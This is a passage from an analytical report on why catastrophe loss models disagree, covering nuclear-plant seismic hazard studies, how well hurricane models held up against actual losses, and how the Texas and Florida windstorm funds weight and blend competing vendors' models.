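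The estimates still changed after the procedure improved. In 1998 Livermore tried out the SSHAC method on the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The estimated shaking with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 rose from 0.28g to 0.45g, mainly because the experts now recognised a separate earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the estimated hazard fell slightly. These changes came from interpreting evidence about earthquakes, and differences of that kind should remain after the procedural faults are fixed.

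The former rivals eventually built a model of earthquake sources together. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the work took four years and that the new model replaced those in use since the late 1980s. A joint model avoids the confusion of two answers, but it also rules out the comparison that exposed Livermore's faulty questions.

### How to take a gap apart

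An insurer can follow a similar order with hurricane models. First it gives both models the same buildings on the same date, with each construction type translated correctly into each vendor's codes. Models fill in missing details with default values, which may differ between vendors. Next it matches the settings, including the version, the hurricane rates, the loss basis, storm surge and demand surge. It swaps components one at a time only after these steps, for example by running both models with the same storm rates or the same winds.

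The table applies these steps to a hypothetical gap. With correct inputs and settings, Model A's 1-in-100 loss is $6.0 billion, and all the changes are to Model B.

| Model B | 1-in-100 loss ($ billion) | Ratio to Model A |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 9.0 | 1.50 |
| With construction codes corrected | 8.1 | 1.35 |
| With settings matched as well | 7.2 | 1.20 |
| With Model A's storm rates as well | 6.6 | 1.10 |

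The vendors' results differ by a factor of 1.50, but their disagreement about the risk is a factor of 1.20. Codes and settings account for the difference, which is more than half of the original gap on a log scale. Storm rates account for about half of the remaining gap, and the wind and damage stages account for the other half.

Swapping parts between models can mislead because vendors adjust the parts of a model to work together. The Texas model with the rarest extreme gusts also has the heaviest damage to newer houses, which suggests this kind of adjustment. Putting another vendor's stronger winds into that model could produce losses that neither vendor would defend. The share of the gap that each part seems to explain can also depend on which part the analyst swaps first, so trying more than one order is worthwhile.

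Finally, the insurer asks whether scientists still disagree about whatever remains. They still dispute, for example, what caused the quiet hurricane seasons of the 1970s and 1980s. The insurer can't settle that dispute with more checking, so the resulting gap belongs in its estimate of uncertainty, unlike a gap caused by a model that produces an earthquake every 20 days.

### Secrecy and convenient choices

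Few insurers can carry out the whole sequence. Vendors keep their formulas secret, and an insurer usually cannot put one vendor's wind field into another's software. Chávez-López notes that a firm without a licence usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see a model's documentation. Expertise is also scarce. Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015) accepts that most actuaries are not experts in catastrophe modelling and have to rely on other people's work. Even Livermore, with public money and access to both sets of inputs, took about six years to go from its first comparison to its revised estimates.

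An insurer can make some checks without the vendor's proprietary information. Lee suggested asking how often a model's hurricanes strike Florida compared with New England, and how many are major storms. An insurer can also use the models to simulate past hurricanes hitting the buildings it insures. These tests may show whether a gap arises in the storm rates or in the later stages without showing why. A gap that an insurer has tried and failed to explain is still uncertainty for that insurer, even if an engineer at one of the vendors could explain it quickly.

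An insurer that can reject a model for scientific reasons can also reject one because it dislikes the result. After RMS released version 11, Nakada reported, some firms issuing catastrophe bonds chose other vendors' models, and many that relied on RMS issued no hurricane bonds that season. Lee told Insurance Journal that rating agencies would accept a switch of models from an insurer with a good explanation. But an insurer can look for that explanation after seeing the modeled losses. It might prefer a low estimate when setting its capital and a high one when asking Florida for a rate increase, and find credible scientific reasons for both choices.

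An insurer can limit this by choosing its tests before it sees the results, using one model for both capital and prices, and examining the low estimate as closely as the high one. The last step is easy to neglect. Nakada complained that Standard & Poor's had apparently asked AIR for a second opinion on some bonds that RMS had modelled, while nobody asked RMS about the bonds that AIR had modelled. In the earthquake case, consultants found that one EPRI team had not fully allowed for past earthquakes near Savannah River, which would make its estimates too low. But the new interviews in 1992 and 1993 covered only Livermore's experts, whose estimates were higher.

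## Whether actual losses have fallen inside the range of the models

The positions described so far imply different patterns in actual losses. If four models' errors are independent, the true value should fall between the lowest and highest estimates about seven times in eight. If the models share large errors, actual losses should often fall outside the range, with every model wrong in the same direction. If mismatched inputs and settings cause most of the gaps between estimates, the range should be wider than necessary and nearly always contain the actual loss.

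### What one disaster can test

Modellers can use a hurricane to test the later stages of a model. They can compare the winds recorded at weather stations with the model's wind field. Claims show how much damage those winds did to each kind of building and how much insurers had to pay. But one storm shows very little about how often such storms occur.

For example, Verisk's 1-in-100 loss for the Texas fund is roughly a 1-in-200 loss in Cotality's model. A year that bad would shift the odds between the two models by a factor of only two. An insurer that had trusted them equally would then favor Verisk's frequency by two to one, which is not enough to settle which model is right.

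WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of model land* (2024) points out that how an insurer should react to a very rare loss depends on how much it trusted the model beforehand. Suppose a model gives a loss a yearly chance of 1 in 200, the insurer is 90% confident in that figure, and the only alternative is 1 in 20. If the loss happens the next year, the insurer's confidence should fall to 47%. An insurer that started out 99% confident should still be 91% confident, and could reasonably put the loss down to bad luck.

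A vendor's estimate for a particular storm is also a different product from its exceedance curve. Vendors usually publish quick estimates within a week or two, according to Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019). At that stage, wind readings are sparse and conflicting, and surveyors have not found much of the hidden damage. Some quick estimates use the closest matching storm in the model's catalogue, which may differ considerably from the real one. A low estimate may therefore result from poor early data rather than a poor model.

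Vendors later reconstruct the storm from corrected measurements and claims, which can take months. Six months after Hurricane Michael, the National Hurricane Center raised its estimate of the landfall wind speed from 155 to 160 miles an hour, which moved the storm from category 4 to category 5. Even a good reconstruction is an imperfect test of the exceedance curve. Guy Carpenter notes that modellers fit each historical storm's winds individually but generate simulated storms by a general method, so an error in either kind of storm may not appear in the other.

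### Hurricanes from 2004 to 2022

The best public evidence is a performance study by Aon in Murphy's papers for the Texas fund. Aon divided insurers' actual hurricane losses by the losses three models estimated, so a ratio above 1 means the model's estimate was too low. Aon labelled the models A, B and C, but they may not be the models with the same letters in its Texas comparison.

| Type of insurer | Model A, 2017–2022 | Model B, 2017–2022 | Model C, 2017–2022 | Blend, 2017–2022 | Blend, 2004–2022 |
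|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Commercial excess and surplus | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Global | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Regional | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Whole industry | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For the whole industry, actual losses were above all three models' estimates in both periods. For 2004 to 2022, they were 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 times the estimates. Aon sees a general improvement for some models in the later years, but the blend of models was too low by the same factor of 1.4 in both periods. The blend did worse for excess and surplus insurers, which cover unusual risks that ordinary insurers turn down.

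On a log scale, the three models' average error for 2017 to 2022 was about 0.31, while the standard deviation between them was only 0.11. Large errors shared by all three models would produce this pattern. An insurer that used the spread between the models as its measure of uncertainty would have expected a much smaller error.

The log of Aon's ratio of 1.4 is 0.34, twice the log spread of the four Texas models at the 1-in-100 level. The comparison is only illustrative, because Aon's ratio covers actual storms across many insurers and contains no error about frequency, while the Texas spread covers one fund's 1-in-100 loss and partly reflects disagreement about frequency. The two sets of models may also differ.

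Some of the shortfall comes from costs the models are not designed to estimate. Aon lists the expense of handling claims, buildings insured for less than their true value, perils or types of cover that the models omit, and "coverage leakage", where insurers pay for damage they did not intend to cover. The Texas fund adds 15% for handling claims. If the same allowance suited the whole industry, it would reduce the three models' ratios to about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.04. All three models' estimates would still be too low, but Model C's would be nearly right, and the other omissions could account for much of the remaining shortfall.

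The blend was 20% too low for national insurers by Aon's ratio and half the actual loss for global ones. If every model had only underestimated the wind, these shortfalls should have been roughly similar, so the difference also suggests causes other than hurricane science. Global insurers may hold more complicated commercial property, or supply poorer data about it. For regional insurers, the actual loss fell inside the range, because Model C overestimated it slightly.

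Aon arranges reinsurance and conducts these studies to protect clients from buying too little, so it has a commercial interest in finding that modeled losses are too low. Still, its result is in the same direction as those of other comparisons between estimates and final losses.

### Ike and Harvey in Texas

Murphy's papers also include Aon's reruns of two past hurricanes over the Texas fund's buildings as of November 2024. Aon compared the results with the fund's original losses, adjusted to January 2025 and excluding claims-handling expenses. All figures are in billions of dollars.

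| Hurricane | Adjusted actual loss | Verisk | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike (2008) | 4.25 | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Harvey (2017) | 1.98 | 2.47 | 1.51 |

Harvey's loss lies between the two models' estimates, and Ike's is far above both. If the models' errors are independent, both estimates should be too high or both too low about half the time, so one such miss in two storms is no surprise. Independent errors are a weaker explanation for the size of the Ike miss. The two estimates for Ike differ by a factor of 1.45, but the adjusted loss is 2.6 times Verisk's estimate and 3.8 times RMS's.

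The adjusted loss is also an estimate. Aon adjusted the whole market's loss in Texas to 2025 and multiplied it by the share the fund had paid at the time, which was 22% for Ike and 8% for Harvey. With Harvey's share, the Ike figure would be about $1.6 billion, almost exactly Verisk's estimate. A larger share makes sense for Ike because it struck Galveston, where the fund insures a lot of property. But the fund's share of the market may have changed since 2008, and the adjusted loss is very sensitive to that share.

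Verisk's exceedance curve includes losses of this size, despite the model's miss on Ike. With long-term rates, Verisk puts the yearly chance of a single event costing $1.64 billion or more at about 1 in 20, and of one costing $4.25 billion or more at about 1 in 55. The model could be wrong about Ike but still correctly estimate how often the fund will lose $4 billion, if some of its other simulated storms are too damaging.

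### First estimates after a disaster

According to Guy Carpenter, vendors' quick loss estimates are more often too low than too high, even AIR's and RMS's estimates for US hurricanes, where vendors have the most experience. Vendors may leave out storm surge, floods or landslides, as well as losses on cars, yachts and infrastructure. Guy Carpenter thinks the bias also has more persistent causes, such as damage that nobody can see in the first weeks.

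Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* reports that the broker JLT Re reached a similar conclusion about major hurricanes since 2004, excluding those of 2017. Vendors' estimates were relatively accurate for wind storms that caused moderate losses but poor for Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where costs outside the models made up much, if not most, of the total. Vendors have since added many of those costs to their models, so the current versions may not repeat these errors.

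Harvey, Irma and Maria struck within about a month in 2017, and how closely vendors agreed varied greatly from storm to storm. For Irma, AIR estimated insured losses of $32 billion to $50 billion in the United States and the Caribbean, according to Verisk's *AIR Worldwide Updates Estimates of Insured Losses for Hurricane Irma* (2017). RMS estimated $35 billion to $55 billion, according to Lloyd's *After the storms*. Lloyd's also gives RMS's range for Harvey, $25 billion to $35 billion, and says that models did worse on Harvey's flooding than on wind.

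The RMS and AIR ranges for Hurricane Maria, which devastated Puerto Rico, did not overlap. Insurance Journal's *RMS Estimates Hurricane Maria's Insured Losses Will Range Between $15B and $30B* (2017) reported that RMS estimated $15 billion to $30 billion and AIR $40 billion to $85 billion. Artemis' *Hurricane Maria a 30bn reinsurance loss* reported that Karen Clark & Company (KCC) put the loss at $30 billion.

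AIR cut its Maria range to between $27 billion and $48 billion in December 2017. Insurance Journal's *AIR Worldwide Updates Hurricane Maria Loss Estimate* (2017) says AIR had re-examined the storm's meteorology, surveyed the damage and reviewed local insurance policies. On a log scale, the revision closed nearly half of the gap between the middles of AIR's and RMS's ranges. That part of the disagreement could be explained, but only after AIR had gathered evidence that nobody had in September.

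KCC and RMS both later claimed success, though neither is a neutral judge of its own estimates. KCC said in Insurance Journal's *2017 hurricane season review and analysis* that actual losses matched its $70 billion total for the season's hurricanes. RMS said it had not needed to revise its figures significantly. But the low ends of RMS's three ranges add up to $75 billion, which is more than KCC's total even though KCC also included Hurricane Nate. The two firms could both be right only if their figures differ in coverage, such as whether they include federal flood insurance.

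Vendors have continued to disagree about more recent disasters. The table gives early estimates, in billions of dollars, for Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in 2024, and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Three vendors' estimates for Milton come from Jergler's *CoreLogic* (2024), and KCC's comes from Claims Journal's *Verisk Estimates Insured Losses for Hurricane Milton at Between $30B and $50B* (2024). The fire estimates come from Insurance Journal's *Verisk Estimates Insured Losses for Palisades and Eaton Fires* (2025) and *KCC Estimates Losses From Palisades and Eaton Wildfires to Be Near $28B* (2025). CoreLogic is now Cotality, and AIR is now Verisk.

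| Disaster | RMS | Verisk | KCC | CoreLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (2017) | 15–30 | 40–85 | 30 | – |
| Milton (2024) | 22–36 | 30–50 | 36 | 17–28 |
| Los Angeles fires (2025) | 20–30 | 28–35 | 28 | 35–45 |
| Isaias (2026) | 2.5–4.5 | 1–2 | 3 | – |

In every row, at least two vendors' ranges do not overlap. If they cover the same losses, at least one range must be wrong. The vendors' order also changes between disasters. Verisk was highest for Maria and Milton but lowest for Isaias, and CoreLogic was lowest for Milton but highest for the fires. Quick estimates therefore contain considerable error specific to each vendor, unlike the Aon results, where the common error was larger.

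Differences in coverage do not explain the gap between the loss estimates for Hurricane Milton. CoreLogic's estimate included federal flood insurance losses, while KCC's and Verisk's excluded them (Carrier Management, 2024). CoreLogic's was still the lowest, so putting the estimates on the same basis would widen the gap.

Beinsure's *Hurricane Isaias insured losses estimated at $1 bn to $2 bn* (2026) reports Verisk's range for Isaias. *KCC Says Isaias Insured Losses to Be $3 Billion* (Rabb, 2026) reports that KCC's estimate includes vehicles and business interruption but not federal flood insurance. Insurers had reported about $582 million of losses in Florida by 25 October, according to Beinsure's *Hurricane Isaias generated more than 55K insurance claims in Florida* (2026), which also gives RMS's range. That figure was preliminary and covered only one state, just over two weeks after landfall,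 so it does not rule out any of the estimates.

Final figures take much longer. Milliman's *Hurricane Milton impacts Florida insurance market* projected that Milton would cost insurers more than $20 billion, as Irma did in 2017 and Ian in 2022, but said the exact amount would not be known for years. Ian falls within the period of Aon's study, over which the blend underestimated losses overall.

### The Tohoku earthquake

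One event can refute a model's frequency assumptions if the model treats that event as impossible. According to PropertyCasualty360, the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of 9, larger than most scientists had thought possible on the Japan Trench, the fault where it happened.

The clearest case of an error that the spread cannot reveal occurs when every vendor follows such a consensus. Every model then gives the event a probability of zero, so the spread is also zero, and an insurer comparing their outputs would see no sign that the shared assumption was wrong.

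Guy Carpenter blames models that had not extrapolated far enough to extreme hazards, and users who did not stress test the assumption. It says the same about the extreme liquefaction that damaged Christchurch, New Zealand, where shaking made wet ground behave like a liquid. Users could have included a magnitude 9 earthquake in a stress test without agreeing on its probability. These examples were chosen after the event, so they show that a consensus can fail badly but not how often it does.

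### Near-term rates from 2006 to 2010

The near-term hurricane rates that vendors introduced in 2006 came with a five-year period to judge them by. Karen Clark's firm compared the losses they implied with what happened, and PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported the results:

| | Insured losses, 2006–2010 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| AIR | 60.4 |
| RMS | 67.2 |
| EQECAT | 68.2 |
| Actual | 15.2 |

The three vendors' near-term rates agreed to within 13%, and all were at least about four times the actual figure. This is a less clear failure of the spread than Tohoku, because the rates estimated an average, while the actual figure came from a single five-year period of a very variable process. Even a perfect estimate of the average could have been far from the outcome.

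Clark's firm calculated the dollar figures by assuming a long-term average loss of $10 billion a year and applying each vendor's percentage increase, according to Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. It did not take them directly from the vendors' models. The initial increases were at least 35%, though AIR cut its own to about 16% in 2007. On the same assumption, the long-term rates would have implied $50 billion over the five years, also more than three times the actual loss. Most of the overestimate therefore came from the five years being quiet, whichever rates an insurer used.

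According to Gray, no major hurricane struck the United States in those five years. At the average rate since 1851, the chance of that is about 6%. If the true rate were 30% higher, the chance would be 2.6%. The quiet spell is therefore weak evidence against the near-term rates, favouring the long-term rate by little more than two to one.

The vendors replied that Clark had misunderstood the models' purpose. RMS said the models estimate an average number of landfalls over many five-year periods, and EQECAT said even several years of losses could not validate any model. EQECAT's David Smith added that the starting date mattered a great deal. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010 but about $15 billion a year from 2004 to 2010, compared with $12 billion to $13 billion a year from the vendors' near-term rates.

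The arithmetic is right, but 2004 and 2005 are poor years to include in the test. Those two destructive seasons had prompted the vendors to raise their rates, so they were not independent evidence that the increase was correct. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS had made a similar argument in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation*, a reply published by Pielke (2007). He argued more convincingly that two years without hurricane losses prove nothing.

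Clark agreed that five years was too short and said her point was that nobody could reliably estimate losses over such a short period. She thought detecting a trend might take a couple of decades. If landfalls rose 30% above her historical average of 1.7 a year, there would be about 13 more hurricanes in 26 years, which is twice the standard error from random variation. For major hurricanes alone, the same test would take nearly 80 years.

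Having many competing forecasts makes skill even harder to identify. Pielke (2009) argues in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* that some predictions will beat the historical average anyway, and that nobody will know for decades whether they did so by luck. Gray reports that RMS reverted to the long-term view for many of its services and clients but kept offering the near-term one. In *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018), RMS still considered its above-average forecast valid.

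### What a proper calibration test would need

An analyst could test an exceedance curve by saving the vendor's version before each hurricane season and recording where the actual loss fell on it. If the curve is right, losses should exceed the 1-in-10 level in about a tenth of the years and the 1-in-100 level in about a hundredth. A few decades of records are enough to check the first rate but not the second, because even over fifty years a portfolio would have a 61% chance of avoiding a 1-in-100 loss if the curve were right, and a 36% chance if such losses were really twice as common.

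Combining regions would supply more data, but the results would not be independent, because one hurricane can strike several regions and one faulty assumption can affect them all. Analysts can test some parts of a model more easily. Guy Carpenter, for example, compared a vendor's return periods for strong winds at Heathrow airport with curves from scientific research, and found them within bounds. The comparison gives some evidence about wind frequency at one site but does not test a national insurer's loss curve.

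A test of whether the range contains the loss from a known storm needs far fewer years. The analyst would use model versions released before the storm, the same buildings and coverages for every vendor's model, corrected wind measurements and final claims. As calculated earlier, the loss should fall outside the range of four models in about one storm in eight if their errors are independent, and in about five in eight if the error they share is twice as large as their individual errors.

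Ten storms would usually be enough to tell these cases apart if the shared error varied from one storm to the next. Four or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time with independent models, but about 96% of the time with the large shared error. A constant shared error, such as an expense that every model omits, would need a different test, because it could shift the estimates for all ten storms in the same direction.

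The data for this comparison are hard to get because insurers own the claims and vendors restrict the use of their results. Verisk's terms, printed in Murphy's papers, forbid clients to share its reports without permission, except with regulators, reinsurers and certain other recipients. RMS also treats its results as confidential. Aon could compare several models because it licenses them and works with many insurers, but it removed the vendors' names from the results it published.

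Frequent model updates make this harder to test. RMS checked its 2025 version against $6 billion of new claims from storms through Hurricane Idalia in 2023. Rerunning one of those storms through the new version would show how well RMS had learned from past losses, but it would not test the model on claims RMS hadn't seen. An insurer that wants such a test has to keep the old version and its output until the next hurricane arrives, then wait for the claims.

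## Averaging rival models into one figure

An insurer has to decide how much reinsurance to buy long before anyone finds out which model was right. When it has estimates from several models, it usually averages them into one figure, called a blend. The blend depends on what the insurer averages and how much weight it gives each model.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging losses

An exceedance curve links losses to probabilities, so an analyst can average two curves in either direction. Frequency blending takes a given loss and averages the models' probabilities of exceeding it. Severity blending takes a given probability and averages the models' losses. With weights w_m that add up to one:

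- frequency blending: P(L > x) = Σ w_m P_m(L > x)
- severity blending: x(p) = Σ w_m x_m(p)

Here P_m(L > x) is model m's probability that the year's loss L exceeds x, and x_m(p) is the loss that model m gives at probability p.

The answers can differ widely. In the earlier example of 1,000 houses with a possible $100,000 claim on each, Model A gives every house a 0.5% chance of damage, Model B gives 2%, and the insurer weights the models equally.

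| | Expected claims | 1-in-100 claims | Chance of more than 21 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 11 | Almost 0 |
| Model B | 20 | 31 | 36% |
| Severity blend | 12.5 | 21 | Under 1% |
| Frequency blend | 12.5 | 30 | 18% |

Severity blending puts the 1-in-100 loss at $2.1 million, or 21 claims, and frequency blending puts it at $3.0 million. Under Model A, 21 claims are practically impossible, while under Model B nearly that many occur in an ordinary year. An insurer that thinks one of the two models is right, but doesn't know which, should use frequency blending. For that insurer, the chance of more than 21 claims is 18%, not 1%, because there is a 50% chance that Model B is right and, if it is, a 36% chance of more than 21 claims. Severity blending suits an insurer that thinks the truth lies between the models. If the real chance of damage were 1.25%, for example, the 1-in-100 figure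 would be 21 claims.

Severity blending and frequency blending always give the same average annual loss. They also agree at any probability where the models all give the same loss. Elsewhere, the difference between them depends on how much the models disagree compared with how much losses vary by chance. In the example, the models' disagreement is much larger than the chance variation. For hurricanes it is much smaller, so the choice of method hardly matters. With equal weights on the four Texas models, severity blending gives a 1-in-50 loss of $3.78 billion, and frequency blending gives about $3.73 billion if the curves are interpolated between the published points.

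### Six sets of weights in Texas

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, or TWIA, uses severity blending. TWIA's *Texas Windstorm Insurance Association 2026 Catastrophe Year Disclosure to the Commissioner* gives the 1-in-50 loss from each model and the weights. In millions of dollars, for Verisk, RMS, Impact Forecasting and Cotality in that order, the calculation is:

0.20 × 4,653 + 0.30 × 3,864 + 0.30 × 3,351 + 0.20 × 3,242 = 3,744

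Adding 15% for the cost of handling claims brings the total to $4,305 million. The weights follow a rule that the fund's actuarial committee recommended in October 2025. The rule gives 20% each to the models with the highest and lowest losses and 30% each to the two in the middle (Insurance Journal, *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season*, 2025).

The fund has used a different set of weights every year since 2021, and Murphy's papers list them. The table applies each set to the 2026 losses, in millions of dollars. This is a new calculation, not one that the fund published.

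| Weights used in | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Blend | With 15% for claims handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 50% | – | – | 4,259 | 4,898 |
| 2022 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3,778 | 4,344 |
| 2023 | 100% | – | – | – | 3,864 | 4,444 |
| 2024 | 75% | 25% | – | – | 4,062 | 4,671 |
| 2025 | 25% | – | 50% | 25% | 3,452 | 3,970 |
| 2026 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 3,744 | 4,305 |

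For the same four models and the same buildings, the required amount ranges from $4.0 billion to $4.9 billion depending on the weights. The board chose the earlier weights for older model versions and for a 1-in-100 loss, so it might not have chosen them for these figures. But the fund accepted every set at some point in the past six years.

Changing the model weights changes the fund's reinsurance purchase by a larger percentage than it changes the loss estimate, because part of the fund's money comes from sources that don't depend on the models. TWIA (2026) set the 1-in-50 loss at $4.3 billion and planned to cover it with $2 billion from funding sources set by law and $2.28 billion of reinsurance, including catastrophe bonds. With the same $2 billion, the fund would have needed about $1.9 billion of reinsurance under the 2025 weights and about $2.9 billion under the 2021 weights.

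For 2024, the TWIA committee recommended the blend of three quarters RMS and one quarter AIR (now Verisk), according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends $6.5B as PML for 2024 Storm Season* (2024). Those weights would have produced a 1-in-100 loss of $7.4 billion, including claims handling, when applied to the model results for the buildings of November 2024. The weights the board adopted for 2025 produced $6.2 billion. The change removed more than $1 billion from the fund's required protection without any new information about hurricanes in Texas.

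The weights also affect who pays for reinsurance. Under Texas law, the fund's member insurers pay for any reinsurance above the required minimum, and they cannot recover this charge through a premium surcharge. If the fund buys the same amount of cover either way, a higher blended figure raises the minimum and so moves part of the cost from those insurers to the fund. The law prevents one conflict of interest by barring the fund from buying this reinsurance from a broker or insurer that helped run the models.

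The committee knew each model's answer when it chose the rule. Artemis' *TWIA committee recommends model weights to set PML* (2025) reports that it wanted to avoid the highest and lowest figures and choose one near the middle, without being overly conservative or leaving the fund under-protected. That is a reasonable aim for a public body, but it is a judgement about how much protection to buy. The state's insurance commissioner can also replace the fund's method.

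In 2025 lawmakers made a larger and more open choice when they cut the required funding from a 1-in-100 loss to a 1-in-50 loss. Under the 2026 weighting rule, the 1-in-100 figure would have been about $7.1 billion, so the new law lowered the requirement by roughly $2.8 billion, three times the largest difference that the six sets of weights can make. For 2027 the fund projects that it will need about $2.05 billion of reinsurance and catastrophe bonds (Evans 2026, *TWIA forecasts $2.05bn reinsurance / cat bond need for 2027*).

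### Ranked weights in Florida

The Texas rule resembles one that Aon had described to the committee. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses, gives the most weight to the models in the middle. The *Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund 2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026), by the fund's consultant, Paragon Strategic Solutions, sets out the current version. The fund ranks six models from lowest to highest by the average yearly loss they predict for it, and weights them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% in that order. Five of the models come from Verisk, Cotality, Moody's, KCC and Impact Forecasting, and the sixth is Florida's own public model. Until 2025 the fund used five models, with weights of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%.

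Paragon Strategic Solutions also published a curve with equal weights, which shows how much the ranking matters. The losses are for a single hurricane, across all the insurers in the fund.

| Return period | Ranked weights ($ billion) | Equal weights ($ billion) | Increase with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-in-10 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 15% |
| 1-in-50 | 45.9 | 51.4 | 12% |
| 1-in-100 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 11% |
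| 1-in-1,000 | 172.0 | 173.9 | 1% |

In Florida, ranked weights give a lower estimate than equal weights, by a tenth or more over much of the curve. The high models must therefore be further above the middle than the low models are below it, since ranked weights would make no difference if the distances were equal. The fund's cover runs out when a hurricane costs insurers about $30.9 billion. Interpolating along the two curves gives such a storm a yearly chance of about 1 in 29 with ranked weights and 1 in 25 with equal weights.

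When the fund divides the cost among policyholders, it sets relative rates for different places and kinds of building using an unweighted average of four of the models.

*An act relating to the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund* (DiCeglie, 2026), a bill by a Florida state senator, would have required the fund to average the results of all the models accepted by the state's hurricane commission. The bill did not mention weights and is most naturally read as requiring a plain average. For the six models in use, a plain average would have produced the higher of the two curves, although other parts of the bill would also have changed premiums. The bill died in the Senate's banking and insurance committee on 13 March 2026 (Florida Senate, *SB 1448*, 2026), so the fund and its consultant still choose the weights.

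### What averaging gains

Averaging has one advantage that does not depend on the models being independent. For n estimates x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, and a true value θ:

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. The average's squared error is therefore never larger than the expected squared error of a model picked at random, and the improvement is greatest when the models disagree most. The average can still be less accurate than the best model, but it is useful when an insurer can't tell which model is best.

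Aon's reruns of Harvey and Ike for the Texas fund show how much the benefit of averaging can vary. For Harvey, one model's estimate was too high and the other's too low, and their average of $1.99 billion was very close to the adjusted actual loss of $1.98 billion. For Ike, both estimates were far too low, so their average of $1.39 billion was less than a third of the actual $4.25 billion.

Blending models also reduces the change in modelled loss when one vendor revises its model. Murphy's papers compare old and new versions on the same buildings. The latest updates changed individual vendors' average annual losses by between −7% and +11%, but the equally weighted average of the four rose by 0.4%. Insurers that buy reinsurance every year value this stability, because a sudden rise in modelled loss can force them to find much more cover within a few months. RMS's version 11 raised the industry's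 1-in-100 loss by about 50%. An insurer that gave RMS a quarter of the weight in a four-model blend would have seen a rise of about 12.5%, if all four models had started with the same loss.

Texas has changed its weights too often to get much of that benefit. On the 2026 losses, switching from the 2024 to the 2025 weights lowers the blend by 15%, and switching from the 2025 to the 2026 weights raises it by 8%. Together, the latest model updates changed the equally weighted average of the 1-in-50 losses by only 2.5%.

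Equal weights are the easiest to defend against the charge that someone chose the weights to get a particular result. Aon's slides for the Texas committee say that equal weights balance each model's strengths and weaknesses. Equal weights also don't require estimating each model's accuracy from a handful of storms, though someone still has to decide which models to include.

### What a single figure hides

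The Texas fund describes its $4.3 billion as the 1-in-50 loss, but the blend doesn't show how much the models differ on the likelihood of such a loss. Interpolation along the curves published by the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, excluding claims handling, puts the yearly chance of a loss that large at roughly 1 in 40 in Verisk's model and 1 in 60 in Cotality's.

In Texas, readers can work out the range of results because the fund publishes each model's output. In Florida, the vendors treat their individual results as confidential, so the public sees a weighted average curve and an equally weighted one, but not the six individual curves. Readers can tell from the two published curves that the models differ, but not by how much or which vendor's model is responsible.

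Averaging also does not remove an error that the models share, and that error can be larger than the effect of changing the weights. In Aon's comparison with actual hurricane losses, the blend of three models was too low by a factor of 1.4 for the industry as a whole. If the same factor applied to the Texas blend, the 1-in-50 loss would be $5.2 billion, more than any of the six sets of weights produces. The factor for regional insurers was only 1.1, which would give $4.1 billion, within the amount the fund adopted. The Texas fund is a regional insurer, so the lower figure may be the better guide, but the fund's estimate for Ike was off by much more than either factor.

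### Giving the extremes less weight

The rules in Texas and Florida assume that an extreme estimate is more likely to be a mistake than one near the middle. That assumption is often sensible, especially for a committee without the expertise to find out why one model's result is so far from the others'.

If the models' errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, equal weights give the most accurate average. Weighting by rank increases the variance of the blend's error only slightly, by about 1% with the Texas weights and about 8% with Florida's. But the Texas rule gives little extra protection against a faulty model. If a mistake doubled Verisk's 1-in-50 loss, the blend would rise by 25% under the Texas rule, compared with 31% under equal weights. For 2026, choosing one over the other changed the result by only $39 million. Florida's 5% weight limits a faulty model's influence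 far more.

The protection against extreme results depends only on how each model's result ranks, so it applies equally to a model that is extreme because its maker did better research. If a vendor corrected a mistake its rivals still made, its model could be given less weight as a result.

Ranking can also make the blended figure jump. Florida ranks the models by average yearly loss and applies the resulting weights to the whole curve. If two models have nearly the same average, a small update can swap their ranks and therefore their weights, even at return periods where their losses are far apart. Paragon Strategic Solutions warns that shifts in the weights may have an amplified effect on estimates above the range of losses that the fund covers, and says the equal-weight curve may prove more stable there. Texas avoids this problem by ranking the models at the same 1-in-50 level that it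 uses for the blended figure. When two models swap places at that level, their losses there are the same, so the blend does not jump.

The assumption about extremes matters most if the models tend to err in one direction. In Aon's study, all three models underestimated losses for the whole industry, so the highest estimate was the closest. If the models still underestimate losses, reducing the weight of the highest estimate, as Texas did with Verisk's, makes the blended figure less accurate.

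## Deciding with the whole range of models

An insurer that blends its models into one figure makes the same decision whether the models nearly agreed or were far apart. Researchers have proposed two ways to use the range itself. One sets capital from the most pessimistic and most optimistic models. The other uses a wider range of models when more is at stake.

### Weighting the most pessimistic model

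Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, consider an insurer that wants the highest expected profit but has to keep its chance of ruin below a limit. The lowest premium it can accept for a new contract is:

p = E + y(Z₁ − Z₀)

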